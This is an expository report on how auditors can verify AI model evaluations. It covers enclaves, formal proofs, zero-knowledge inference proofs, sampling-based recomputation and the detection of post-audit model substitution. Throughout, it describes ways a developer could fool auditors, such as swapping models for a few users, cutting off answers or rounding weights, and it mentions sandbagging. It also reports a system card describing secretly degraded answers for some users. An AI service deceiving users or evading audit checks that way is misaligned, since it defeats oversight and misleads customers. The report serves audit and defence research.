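Software can match a complete measurement and still have security flaws. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on a company that, like Phala, runs AI models in enclaves. The enclave was running the software it was supposed to run, but on November 8 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models. The intruder could have watched the requests that one server was processing, including confidential ones, and also took account details for about 100 users from a system outside the enclaves.

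An audit's test machine would be harder for an outsider to break into than NEAR AI's service, because it doesn't have to accept requests from the public. The developer is a bigger concern, because it may have written the software that runs the model and could leave a flaw there on purpose. If someone found the flaw later, the developer could call it a mistake, and the NEAR AI case shows that this would be believable.

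#### Public code and public logs

Reproducible builds let an auditor confirm that the enclave is running the published code, but they are hard to achieve. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult. Reproducible builds also can't reveal a flaw in the source code itself. NEAR AI's code and settings, for example, were public before the attack.

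Public logs let outsiders check which software a company ran on a given day. Apple uses one for Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests too demanding for a phone. As Unmitigated Risk explains, Apple publishes every production build in the log, and its devices connect only to servers whose measurements match an entry. This makes it hard to give one user a special version in secret, because that version would have to appear in the log too.

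But someone has to review the software that the logs point to. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. Miller reports that teemoon warned about a related weakness in August but missed both flaws that the attacker used. In another case, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, missed a flaw in the encryption offered by Venice, a company that resells access to models. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underlying these services, by the company zkSecurity in 2025.

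The same approach would get less scrutiny at a frontier developer, since its code is mostly secret and a log would contain only hashes of programs that outsiders can't read. The log would still stop the developer from quietly replacing the evidence, so an investigator with a right to see the code could later establish what had been running.

#### Proving what the software does

Reviewers miss things partly because they can't consider every input a program might receive. Formal verification deals with this by proving mathematically that a program has a given property in every case the proof covers. In December 2026, Kang presented Confine, which applies formal verification to AI models in enclaves through two designs.

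Verity, a service its makers built so that they could verify it, runs the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B. The proofs show that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. The first guarantee rules out a subtle leak. A language model stores intermediate results in memory as it generates text, and careless reuse of that memory could let one person's medical question affect the next person's answer.

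Bastion proves a narrower claim, that the compiled version of an existing program, llama2.c, can't create, change or delete files and can write output only to one designated private channel. The proof required no changes to llama2.c, and it holds for any set of weights with the layout of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. An evaluator could therefore know, without seeing the developer's weights, that the program couldn't save a copy of the questions. But Bastion's guarantees concern privacy, so they wouldn't show that the program had computed the model's answers correctly.

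Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than these, and the programs that spread them over many GPUs are far more complicated than llama2.c. Developers would also want to keep those programs secret. Imamura's auditing enclave could help with that, because it can accept a formal proof as a private input, check it against the secret source code and publish the verdict. The claim proved would be public, so a relying party could read exactly what the developer had shown and under which assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, gives a weaker verdict because it shows only that no failure appeared during that run.

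Both of Confine's designs still rely on attestation to show that the verified program is the one running. Someone who could forge the attestation with a stolen key could run a different program, and the proof would not apply to it.

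## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in the hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on a secret key inside a chip, so the attacks on enclave hardware would not help a developer forge one. The developer runs the model and then does a much longer calculation to produce the proof, a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. If the committed weights did not give the stated output, making a file that passes the check should take more computing power than anyone has.

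Until recently, the extra calculation needed for a proof was too slow to be useful. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that ZKML, a 2024 system, needed about an hour for one run of a model with 81 million parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype that processes about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion parameters. Proofs are now fast enough for some audits, but they protect only the developer's secrets.

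### How a proof of one answer works

Most provers for large models rely on commitments, the sumcheck protocol and lookup tables. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes these as the building blocks that use most of the computing resources.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights. With an ordinary file hash, an auditor can only compare whole files. The commitments in these systems also let the developer reveal one value calculated from the weights, such as a weighted sum, and prove that it is correct.

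Next, the developer writes the model's computation as arithmetic in a finite field, here the whole numbers below some prime p, with results that wrap round at p as hours do on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. A model's weights are fractions, so the developer multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187.

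Wrapping could let a dishonest developer swap one number for another. If p were 101, for example, a total of 102 would count as 1. Solberg prevents this by proving limits on the size of every quantity in the calculation.

#### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. For example, if matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the developer claims that the last number is 51.

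The auditor could repeat the whole multiplication, but there is a cheaper way. The auditor picks a random number, say 10, and adds ten times the second column to the first column in both B and the claimed product. B shrinks to the column (65, 87), and the claimed product shrinks to (239, 553). Multiplying A by (65, 87) gives

1 × 65 + 2 × 87 = 239
3 × 65 + 4 × 87 = 543

The second result should have been 553, so the claim is false. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this check takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

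The check works because errors rarely cancel. If a row of the claimed product contains errors e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, the check misses them only when e<sub>1</sub> + r × e<sub>2</sub> = 0, where r is the random number. At most one value of r satisfies that equation, and r is drawn from 2.1 billion possible values, so the developer has almost no chance of passing the check with a wrong product.

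A developer who knew in advance that r would be 10 could cheat by claiming a second row of (33, 51). The check would give 33 + 510 = 543, and the auditor would accept the false row. The developer therefore has to commit to the answer before anyone picks r. In practice, the developer computes r by hashing everything committed so far, so changing the answer would also change r, and no auditor needs to be present.

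#### Checking it without seeing the weights

In that check the auditor had to see B, which in a real model would hold the secret weights. The sumcheck protocol avoids this. The auditor picks another random number, say 3, and adds three times the second row to the first in both A and the claimed product. A shrinks to (10, 14), and the claimed product shrinks to 239 + 3 × 553 = 1,898. The true total is

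10 × 65 + 14 × 87 = 650 + 1,218 = 1,868

The developer now has to defend 1,898. A straight line that passes through 10 and then 14 is 10 + 4t, and one that passes through 65 and then 87 is 65 + 22t. Multiplying them gives

g(t) = (10 + 4t)(65 + 22t) = 88t² + 480t + 650

Here g(0) is 650 and g(1) is 1,218, so an honest developer would send this formula, and the auditor would confirm that the two values add up to the total. A developer who falsely claimed a total of 1,898 would need a different formula, such as 88t² + 480t + 665, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1,898. The auditor then picks a random t, say 5. The false formula gives 5,265, but the two lines give 30 × 175 = 5,250. Two different quadratic formulas agree at two points at most, so a random t will almost certainly expose the lie.

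For this last step, the auditor needs only the numbers 30 and 175. Each is a weighted sum of the entries in one matrix, and the developer can reveal such a sum from a commitment. Longer sums take more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes only 12 rounds.

Each revealed number still leaks a little information about the weights. A proof is zero-knowledge only if the developer masks these numbers with random values, which Solberg's system does not do. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of its proofs would give away a secret model, and recommends the system only for open-weight models.

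#### Looking up everything else

A language model also uses functions that aren't sums and products, such as exponentials. The developer can put every valid pair of input and output in a table and prove that each pair in the calculation comes from it. For a simplified case, suppose the table holds the squares 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the calculation used 4 twice and 9 once. Then for any X,

1/(X + 4) + 1/(X + 4) + 1/(X + 9) = 2/(X + 4) + 1/(X + 9)

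The left side has a term for each use, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry is used. A false value such as 5 would add 1/(X + 5) to the left, and no term on the right could match it. The auditor tests the equation at one random X.

Even this can fail, because totals wrap around to zero at p, so a false value used exactly p times would add nothing. One run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller than p.

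Softmax, the step in which the model weighs earlier tokens against each other, depends on too many numbers at once for a single lookup table. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) instead splits each exponent into digits, looks up each digit in a small table and multiplies the results. This works because e<sup>a+b</sup> = e<sup>a</sup> × e<sup>b</sup>.

### What rounding does to the claim

The proof covers the rounded model, which differs slightly from the model most developers serve. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it is busier, and a tiny difference can change one token and therefore every token after it. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer,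 which whole-number arithmetic provides.

Solberg measured the difference on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. On Wikipedia text, the rounded version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, so the two would often write different replies to the same prompt. Test scores changed much less. The rounded versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a maths test.

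Even a gap of 1.7 points could matter near a danger threshold, as with the compressed model in the Cambridge enclave. General tests also don't show whether rounding affects refusals or knowledge of pathogens in the same way. The developer usually chooses the rounding method, so a developer that wanted a low score would have a reason to round crudely. The auditor could guard against this by comparing the rounded and original models on public questions. A better solution is for the developer to serve the rounded model to customers too, so that they use the same model that was tested.

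### From one answer to a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to combine proofs of single outputs into a certificate for a whole test. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on every item in a dataset and proves each output. Together, the proofs certify that a model with fixed, private weights reaches a stated level of accuracy or fairness. The method was general, but the models were tiny. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues count at most about 250,000 parameters.

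Such a certificate has to cover the questions and the marking as well as the model. Unless the developer commits to the full list of questions, it could leave out the ones that gave unwelcome results. If another AI model marks the answers, the marking needs a proof too.

ZKAudit, a protocol that Kang's group published the same year, extended the idea to training data. The developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then uses further proofs to answer an auditor's questions, such as whether the data contained a particular copyrighted work. ZKAudit worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. It kept the data and weights secret but revealed the model's architecture.

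With both methods, the developer sees all of the auditor's questions, because whoever makes the proof has to run the model on them. If the developer committed to the weights first, it can't retrain the model to do badly on that test, but the auditor would need new questions for the next model. Other cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted questions, but Xia and colleagues note that those protect confidentiality and don't verify the result.

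### How fast are the provers?

Early proof systems for language models were limited to small models or single runs. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one run of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. A 500-token reply would have needed 500 such proofs, because a model runs once for each token it writes.

*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) and *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) remove that repetition by waiting until the reply is complete and then proving all of it at once. This works because each token depends only on the ones before it, so a single pass through the finished text covers every step the model took. DeepProve proves about 86 tokens a minute for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take over 19 hours. Splitting the work across many machines raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

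*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) focuses on flexibility instead. It provides separate proofs for the standard operations in a language model, so a developer can combine them into a prover for a new architecture.

The biggest jump came with GPUs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's researchers built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the proving work grows with the number of parameters used. FlashProve also proves requests in batches, at 111 tokens a second with 24 requests at a time but only 17 with one.

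The last column below extends each system's reported speed to 100,000 tokens.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds | 11 hours |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | About 32 tokens in 22 seconds | 19 hours |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.3 seconds per token | 8 hours |
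| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | 19 hours |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 GPU | 111 tokens per second | 15 minutes |
| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 41–65 tokens per second | 26–40 minutes |

Xia and colleagues, who collected several of these figures, warn that such results aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and rounding. Even so, the change is large. FlashProve processes tokens about 60 times as fast as the Cambridge group's enclave, which had no GPU and ran a model one-fiftieth the size of Maverick.

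FlashProve's figure counts all the tokens that a proof processes, but according to Solberg, each proof by default checks only the token that follows a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. Checking 100,000 reply tokens that way would take more than ten days if every proof covered a full passage. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but by a looser standard than whether it was the model's top choice. Solberg also points out that FlashProve can't distinguish a complete reply from one that someone cut short. A developer could therefore lower a score in a safety test by cutting off the model's answers.

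Solberg has a rival system to promote, but the comparison also reports FlashProve's advantages. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights and take up about 19 megabytes, while Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 135 megabytes and doesn't reliably hide anything.

### Did a start-up solve the problem in August?

On 11 August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding. In its launch post, the company said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible. We solved it." noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* compares this claim with the company's more modest technical post, where Attestable described its benchmarks as alpha results with a lot of optimisation still to do. In the test, which used Google's Gemma 4 31B, the prover handled up to 16,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of the model's limit, and rounded all matrix multiplications to whole numbers.

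The reported speed on a single H100 was 53 tokens a second for one long sequence and 77 for a batch of four shorter ones. Those speeds looked extraordinary next to DeepProve's in August, but they now look plausible because Solberg reached similar speeds three months later on a model of similar size and published the code.

As of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system, published an analysis of how hard its proofs would be to fake, or released anything that would let outsiders repeat its benchmarks. A fast prover is easy to build if the check is weak. Attestable may well have a sound system, but what it had published didn't give an auditor enough reason to rely on it. Even the speeds it reported didn't justify the word "solved".

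### How far is this from a frontier model?

Model size is no longer the main obstacle. Maverick's size is already within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimated for the largest models. Unlike an enclave, a prover doesn't have to fit the whole model on its GPUs. FlashProve keeps the weights in about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory and sends them to a single GPU one layer at a time.

The length of the text is a bigger problem. FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens has room for a multiple-choice question and a short answer. Frontier models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a test of an AI agent can run much longer. Solberg's prover reaches 16,384 tokens, where the attention step, whose cost grows with the square of the length, is already about half the work. If the rest grew in proportion to length, a text 16 times longer would take

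199 × 256 + 199 × 16 ≈ 54,000 seconds,

or 15 hours, compared with under seven minutes at 16,384 tokens. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests why developers of provers haven't simply raised the limit.

Proving a computation also takes far more GPU time than running it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 times for Sable. If a test costs $1,000 in GPU time, proving it with FlashProve would cost $72,000 to $94,000. An auditor might accept that cost for an important test, but no developer could afford it for every customer's request.

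Xia and colleagues explain that the extra work arises partly because provers, until very recently, hardly used the low-precision arithmetic circuits that make AI chips fast. The prover must also account for every intermediate number in the calculation. For one 16,384-token run, Solberg's system commits to about 600 billion of them, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each, so it handles one layer at a time and recalculates numbers instead of storing them. Better hardware may reduce some of this overhead. Other researchers, including Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, accept less certainty to avoid it.

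Nobody has announced a proof for a closed frontier model. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, according to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a report for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

### Proofs about training

Some safety claims concern how a developer made a model, such as how much computing power the training took or whether the data left out certain material. These are harder to prove, because each training step takes more computation than inference and training has an enormous number of steps. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA, a prover for a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computation, needs two to four minutes to prove each training step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. An earlier estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite put the overhead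 for full training at about 500,000 times.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a design that they think would cut this to single-digit percentages. It saves work by proving only random samples:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the developer's machines hash some of the intermediate numbers in each layer at every step. Devices that belong to the auditor hash the traffic between the servers.
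3. Once these hashes are final, the auditor picks steps and numbers at random. The developer reloads the saved weights, repeats the step and proves in zero knowledge that the chosen numbers match the hashes and follow from the declared procedure.

The design has so few numbers to prove that it can feasibly check the floating-point arithmetic the GPUs actually did, including its rounding, instead of a whole-number substitute.

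The sampling is much better at catching widespread errors than rare ones. If 1% of the numbers in a set are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples all miss them is 0.99<sup>4605</sup>, or about 10<sup>−20</sup>. If one number in a million is wrong, the chance that the same number of samples would include an error is less than 0.5%. The design therefore suits a claim such as "this run used no more than the declared computing power" better than a claim that nobody tampered with a few numbers.

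Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer of a model like Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would pay an extra $2–10 million on a $100 million training run. Most of that would be spent on making the GPUs produce exactly the same result every time. The estimate for that expense comes from a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and it leaves out a common way of splitting large models across GPUs. With existing software, making that method repeatable would reduce the bandwidth between GPUs by 64–89%.

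They think a working proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months (mid-2029), and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights. They write that nobody has done this in zero knowledge for even a million parameters. That presumably refers to full training with floating-point numbers, since they also describe VeriLoRA as proving backpropagation for fine-tuning. If proving backpropagation were infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

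The estimate looks optimistic for frontier developers in particular. The design doesn't yet cover models that, like Maverick, use only part of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that both are increasingly important at the frontier. The design also leaves out training spread over several data centres.

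This design also needs trusted hardware. If the developer produced all the hashes itself, it could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The auditor's devices on the network are meant to tie the record to real machines. Someone has to build and install those devices and stop the developer from tampering with them, and enclaves pose the same problems.

### Proofs and enclaves compared

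| | Enclave with a confidential GPU | Zero-knowledge proof of inference |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to trust | The chip maker, whoever holds the machine and the attestation software | Cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Extra computing | Usually 1–40%, sometimes over 100% | About 40–95 times the original work |
| Weights hidden from the auditor | Yes | Yes, if the proof is zero-knowledge |
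| Questions hidden from the developer | Yes | No |
| Model tested | The original, if it fits in memory | Usually a rounded version |
| What it can run | Almost any program | So far, mostly the model's own calculation |

A proof gives an auditor much stronger evidence than an attestation that the committed weights produced an answer. Solberg calculates that each attempt to cheat has about a 2<sup>−103</sup> chance of success, under standard assumptions about hash functions. The evidence also lasts longer, because anyone can recheck a stored proof years later without having the weights or asking the developer, whereas an attestation loses its value if someone shows that its signing key could have leaked.

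The auditor still has to trust the program that checks the proof. FlashProve provides two such programs, and uses the proof assistant Lean to show that the slower one accepts only statements covered by FlashProve's security theorem. The faster one agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean proofs and working code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The prover isn't formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't make an auditor accept a false answer, but it could break the masking and leak the developer's weights.

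Enclaves are better than proofs for most of what auditors want to do. They can run a probe on activations, fine-tune a model to expose sandbagging or let an AI agent read private code. Proofs of some of these are possible in principle. A simple probe, for example, is only one more weighted sum, so it would add little work to a proof of the model's answer. But the developer would have to see the probe to prove its result.

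An auditor could use an enclave to keep test questions secret and proofs to check the enclave's answers. Suppose a developer commits to a rounded model and runs it in an enclave on 1,000 secret questions. The auditor then reveals 50 of them at random and asks for a proof of each answer. If the developer had broken the enclave and changed 100 of the 1,000 answers, the chance that the sample included none of them would be about 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%. At 1,000 tokens per question and Sable's speeds, the proofs would take 13 to 20 minutes of GPU time for a model with 32 billion parameters. A closed model would need a prover that also hides the weights. The auditor would have to retire the 50 revealed questions, and a developer that had broken the enclave might have read the other 950.

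## How can anyone tell that the audited model is the one in use?

An audit covers one model in one set-up at one time, but customers use whatever the developer is running today. With provable inference, which is evidence that ties an output to a particular set of weights, a customer could tell whether the model that answered was the one that passed the audit. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this looks feasible with current methods and is commercially useful. But a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights, so even perfect evidence about the weights would not reveal every change.

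### What changes after an audit

Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, recounts that Fable's system card described a classifier to detect people using the model to develop frontier language models. Anthropic would silently give these users worse answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's activations or applying a little extra fine-tuning. After a public outcry, Anthropic began openly passing such requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

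None of the three original methods has to change the main weights file. Hidden instructions go into the prompt, steering changes the model's internal values only while it runs, and this kind of fine-tuning can store its changes in a small separate file. A hash of the main file would therefore still match the one the auditor recorded. The hash check would detect the switch to Opus 4.8, though, because that model has different weights.

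| Change after the audit | Does a hash of the weights file catch it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or fine-tuning of the main file | Yes |
| Another model for some requests | Yes, if someone checks those requests |
| Compression to fewer bits per weight | Yes, unless the software compresses the weights after loading them |
| A small add-on file of fine-tuned weights | Only if the hash includes the add-on |
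| Steering, a new system prompt or different content filters | No |
| Different sampling settings, software or chips | No |

Changes in the last two rows can matter a great deal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing its most likely words. The weights were fine, but the bug put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. Even a change of number format or hardware can alter an audit's verdict when a score is close to the threshold. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), which examines this problem in fairness audits, recommends listing every configuration the deployer may run and limiting the audit's claim to those.

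An auditor should therefore ask for a commitment to the whole configuration. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) lists items that a hash of a model's main weights leaves out, including the software version, the sampling rule for choosing the next token, and the version of the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) sets out a more ambitious goal, a single published identifier that covers weights, number formats, hidden prompts and the sampling rule.

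Some models keep learning while in use, which makes a fixed hash useless within minutes. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a chain of hashes for these models. Each new hash covers the current weights, the previous hash and the latest training data, so nobody can rewrite the history unnoticed. Since a hash doesn't show how large an update was, the developer would also report how much the model's answers to a fixed set of questions had changed.

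### Signing every reply

The most direct method is to have an enclave serve customers and sign each reply together with the prompt and the hash of the weights, as in Schnabl and colleagues' protocol. In *KNOX* (2026), the signed statement also includes evidence that a protected GPU took part.

With an open-weight model, a customer can check the hash independently by downloading the weights and running Tinfoil's software on them to compute the hash that the enclave should report. With a closed model, the customer has to rely on the auditor to say which hash is correct.

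The signed input is harder to check than the signed output, because it usually includes a system prompt that the customer never sees. The developer could commit to that prompt separately and show it to the auditor. Otherwise, the customer would know which weights produced the output but not what instructions the prompt contained. The signature also proves nothing if the developer has broken the enclave's security.

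### Recomputing a sample

A developer that doesn't want enclaves on all its servers could log its prompts and replies and let a checker rerun some of them on the audited weights. Checking a reply is often three to five times as fast as generating it, according to Karvonen and colleagues, because the model can process a finished reply in one pass. For a closed model, the checker would need to run the weights on a secure machine.

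A checker who required identical text would wrongly accuse honest developers, because the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. Rounding depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and that order varies with the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies, even though it always chose the most likely token.

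#### Recording the conditions

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this apparent randomness disappears if the checker knows the conditions of the original run: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the developer split the model across chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except for some compressed models whose software added partial results in whichever order they finished.

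The checker can use different chips from the developer's. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates each rounding step of four types of Nvidia GPU. For one part of the small model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. The developer would need to store only a hash of a few numbers from late in the calculation, because any earlier difference would almost certainly change them. The program doesn't yet handle models that use only part of their weights for each token, as many frontier models do, but Cankaya expects the method to extend to them.

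#### Allowing for small differences

Karvonen and colleagues instead tolerate rounding but remove the deliberate randomness. To choose a token, a model gives each candidate a score, the software adds random noise, and the highest total wins. If ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, g<sub>i</sub> its noise and T the temperature (a setting for how varied the replies are), the software picks the token with the largest

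ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the developer and the checker share the seed, they add the same noise.

Suppose T is 1, "river" scores 3.00 and "lake" scores 2.60, and the noise is 0.20 for "river" and 1.10 for "lake". The totals are 3.20 and 3.70, so the model writes "lake". On the checker's GPU the scores are 3.01 and 2.59, so the totals are 3.21 and 3.69, and "lake" still wins. If the developer had returned "river", the checker would have found its total 0.48 below that of "lake", far more than rounding could explain.

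In tests on three open-weight models, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens. It was less sensitive when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, and for one model it then missed a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1, at least when the checker averaged the differences.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder, because a checker without it can only test whether the text is about as likely as the audited model's usual output. Karvonen and colleagues passed that test with a compressed model by adjusting its temperature until the average likelihood of its output matched the audited model's.

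### How many replies are enough?

Suppose a share f of replies doesn't come from the audited model, and a checker who always recognises a false reply picks k replies at random. Each pick misses the substitution with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one false reply is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

For f = 1% and k = 300, that is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The total number of replies hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion replies as for a million.

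| Share of replies substituted | Chance that 300 checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

Running thousands of checks is feasible. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about 30 server processors one day, including the overhead of imitating a GPU.

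Real checks sometimes miss a false reply. If a check detects a false reply with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)<sup>k</sup>. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the developer cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes only 1% of the false replies. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one false reply, instead of the 29 needed if checks never missed.

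#### When only a few people get a different model

The bottom row of the table is the worrying one for safety. Suppose a service has 100 million users and the developer gives 100 of them a model with weaker safeguards. If those 100 people use the service as much as everyone else, f is one in a million, and an auditor who makes 300 checks will almost certainly find nothing. Forethought warns that a developer could aim hidden changes at a demographic group, a political party or a single person.

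If the auditor sends questions from its own account, the developer's special treatment doesn't apply to them, so f is zero and no number of checks will help. The auditor has to sample real customers' traffic, which raises privacy problems, although an enclave could do the checking without showing anyone the conversations.

An auditor who suspects which group is affected can sample that group separately, and would then need only one reply to any of the 100 users. Signed replies work better because each customer can check their own. The 100 users would see the wrong hash if their software checked for it.

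### Committing first and checking later

Sampling works only if the developer can't alter its records after learning what the auditor will check. Commit-and-sample schemes therefore require the developer to publish hashes of its work first. Jin, Zhang and colleagues built one such scheme, AFTUNE, for both fine-tuning and inference (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026).

AFTUNE divides a model into blocks of neighbouring layers and hashes the numbers that pass from one block to the next. The customer later picks some blocks at random. An enclave loads only those blocks, repeats their calculations and compares the results with the record. The model can therefore be much larger than the enclave can hold, and the main work can run on unprotected GPUs.

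Recording added 11–28% to the time needed to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. If a developer falsified 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the customer checked ten, the customer would have about a 65% chance of catching this. A careful cheat would falsify as few blocks as possible, and with one false block, the same ten checks would succeed only 1% of the time.

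Rounding limits AFTUNE's use for inference. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, honest recalculations differed so much that Jin and colleagues could hide manipulation within the tolerance allowed for these differences. Using 32-bit numbers shrank the differences by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it doubles the memory a model needs.

Other schemes check the record without an enclave. In Anchuri and colleagues' scheme, the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals a few along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds, rather than minutes for the full proofs they considered, but a single check gives weaker assurance. They also describe a version with two competing servers. If the servers disagree, a checker can identify the correct output in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically with the calculation's length.

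Guo and colleagues combine sampling with proofs. Their auditor poses as an ordinary user and asks for a proof only after receiving the reply. Each proof shows how far the token scores were from those of the committed model at full precision. Over many requests, these differences distinguish a substituted or compressed model from normal rounding error. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%.

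#### Cheating that costs money

Guo and colleagues assume that a developer who cheats does so to save money, and on at least 10% of requests. Several other schemes rest on similar assumptions. These assumptions are less well suited to a safety audit than to a customer who fears paying for a large model and getting a small one.

Some schemes compare compact fingerprints of a model's activations. A developer could write a reply with an unaudited model, run the audited model over the finished text and submit the resulting fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that these would match perfectly, because they show only that the audited model could have processed the text. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its own protocol has this limit. To escape detection under that protocol, a cheating developer usually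 has to run the audited model as well, which takes nearly as much computation as serving it honestly.

That removes the profit from secretly using a cheaper model. But a developer that wants to give an important customer a model without safeguards might pay to run both. Recomputation with a shared seed is stronger against this, because the audited model would have produced different words.

### Testing through the public interface

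Even without the developer's help, an outsider can compare a service's replies with those of a reference copy of the model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested services that run two families of models. Its method passed all 26 honest services and detected a 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, a few cents in fees and a few minutes of GPU time. The method needs a copy of the model to score the replies, and outsiders don't have one if the model is closed. *FlashProve-Next* describes substitution at low rates as undetectable from the text alone.

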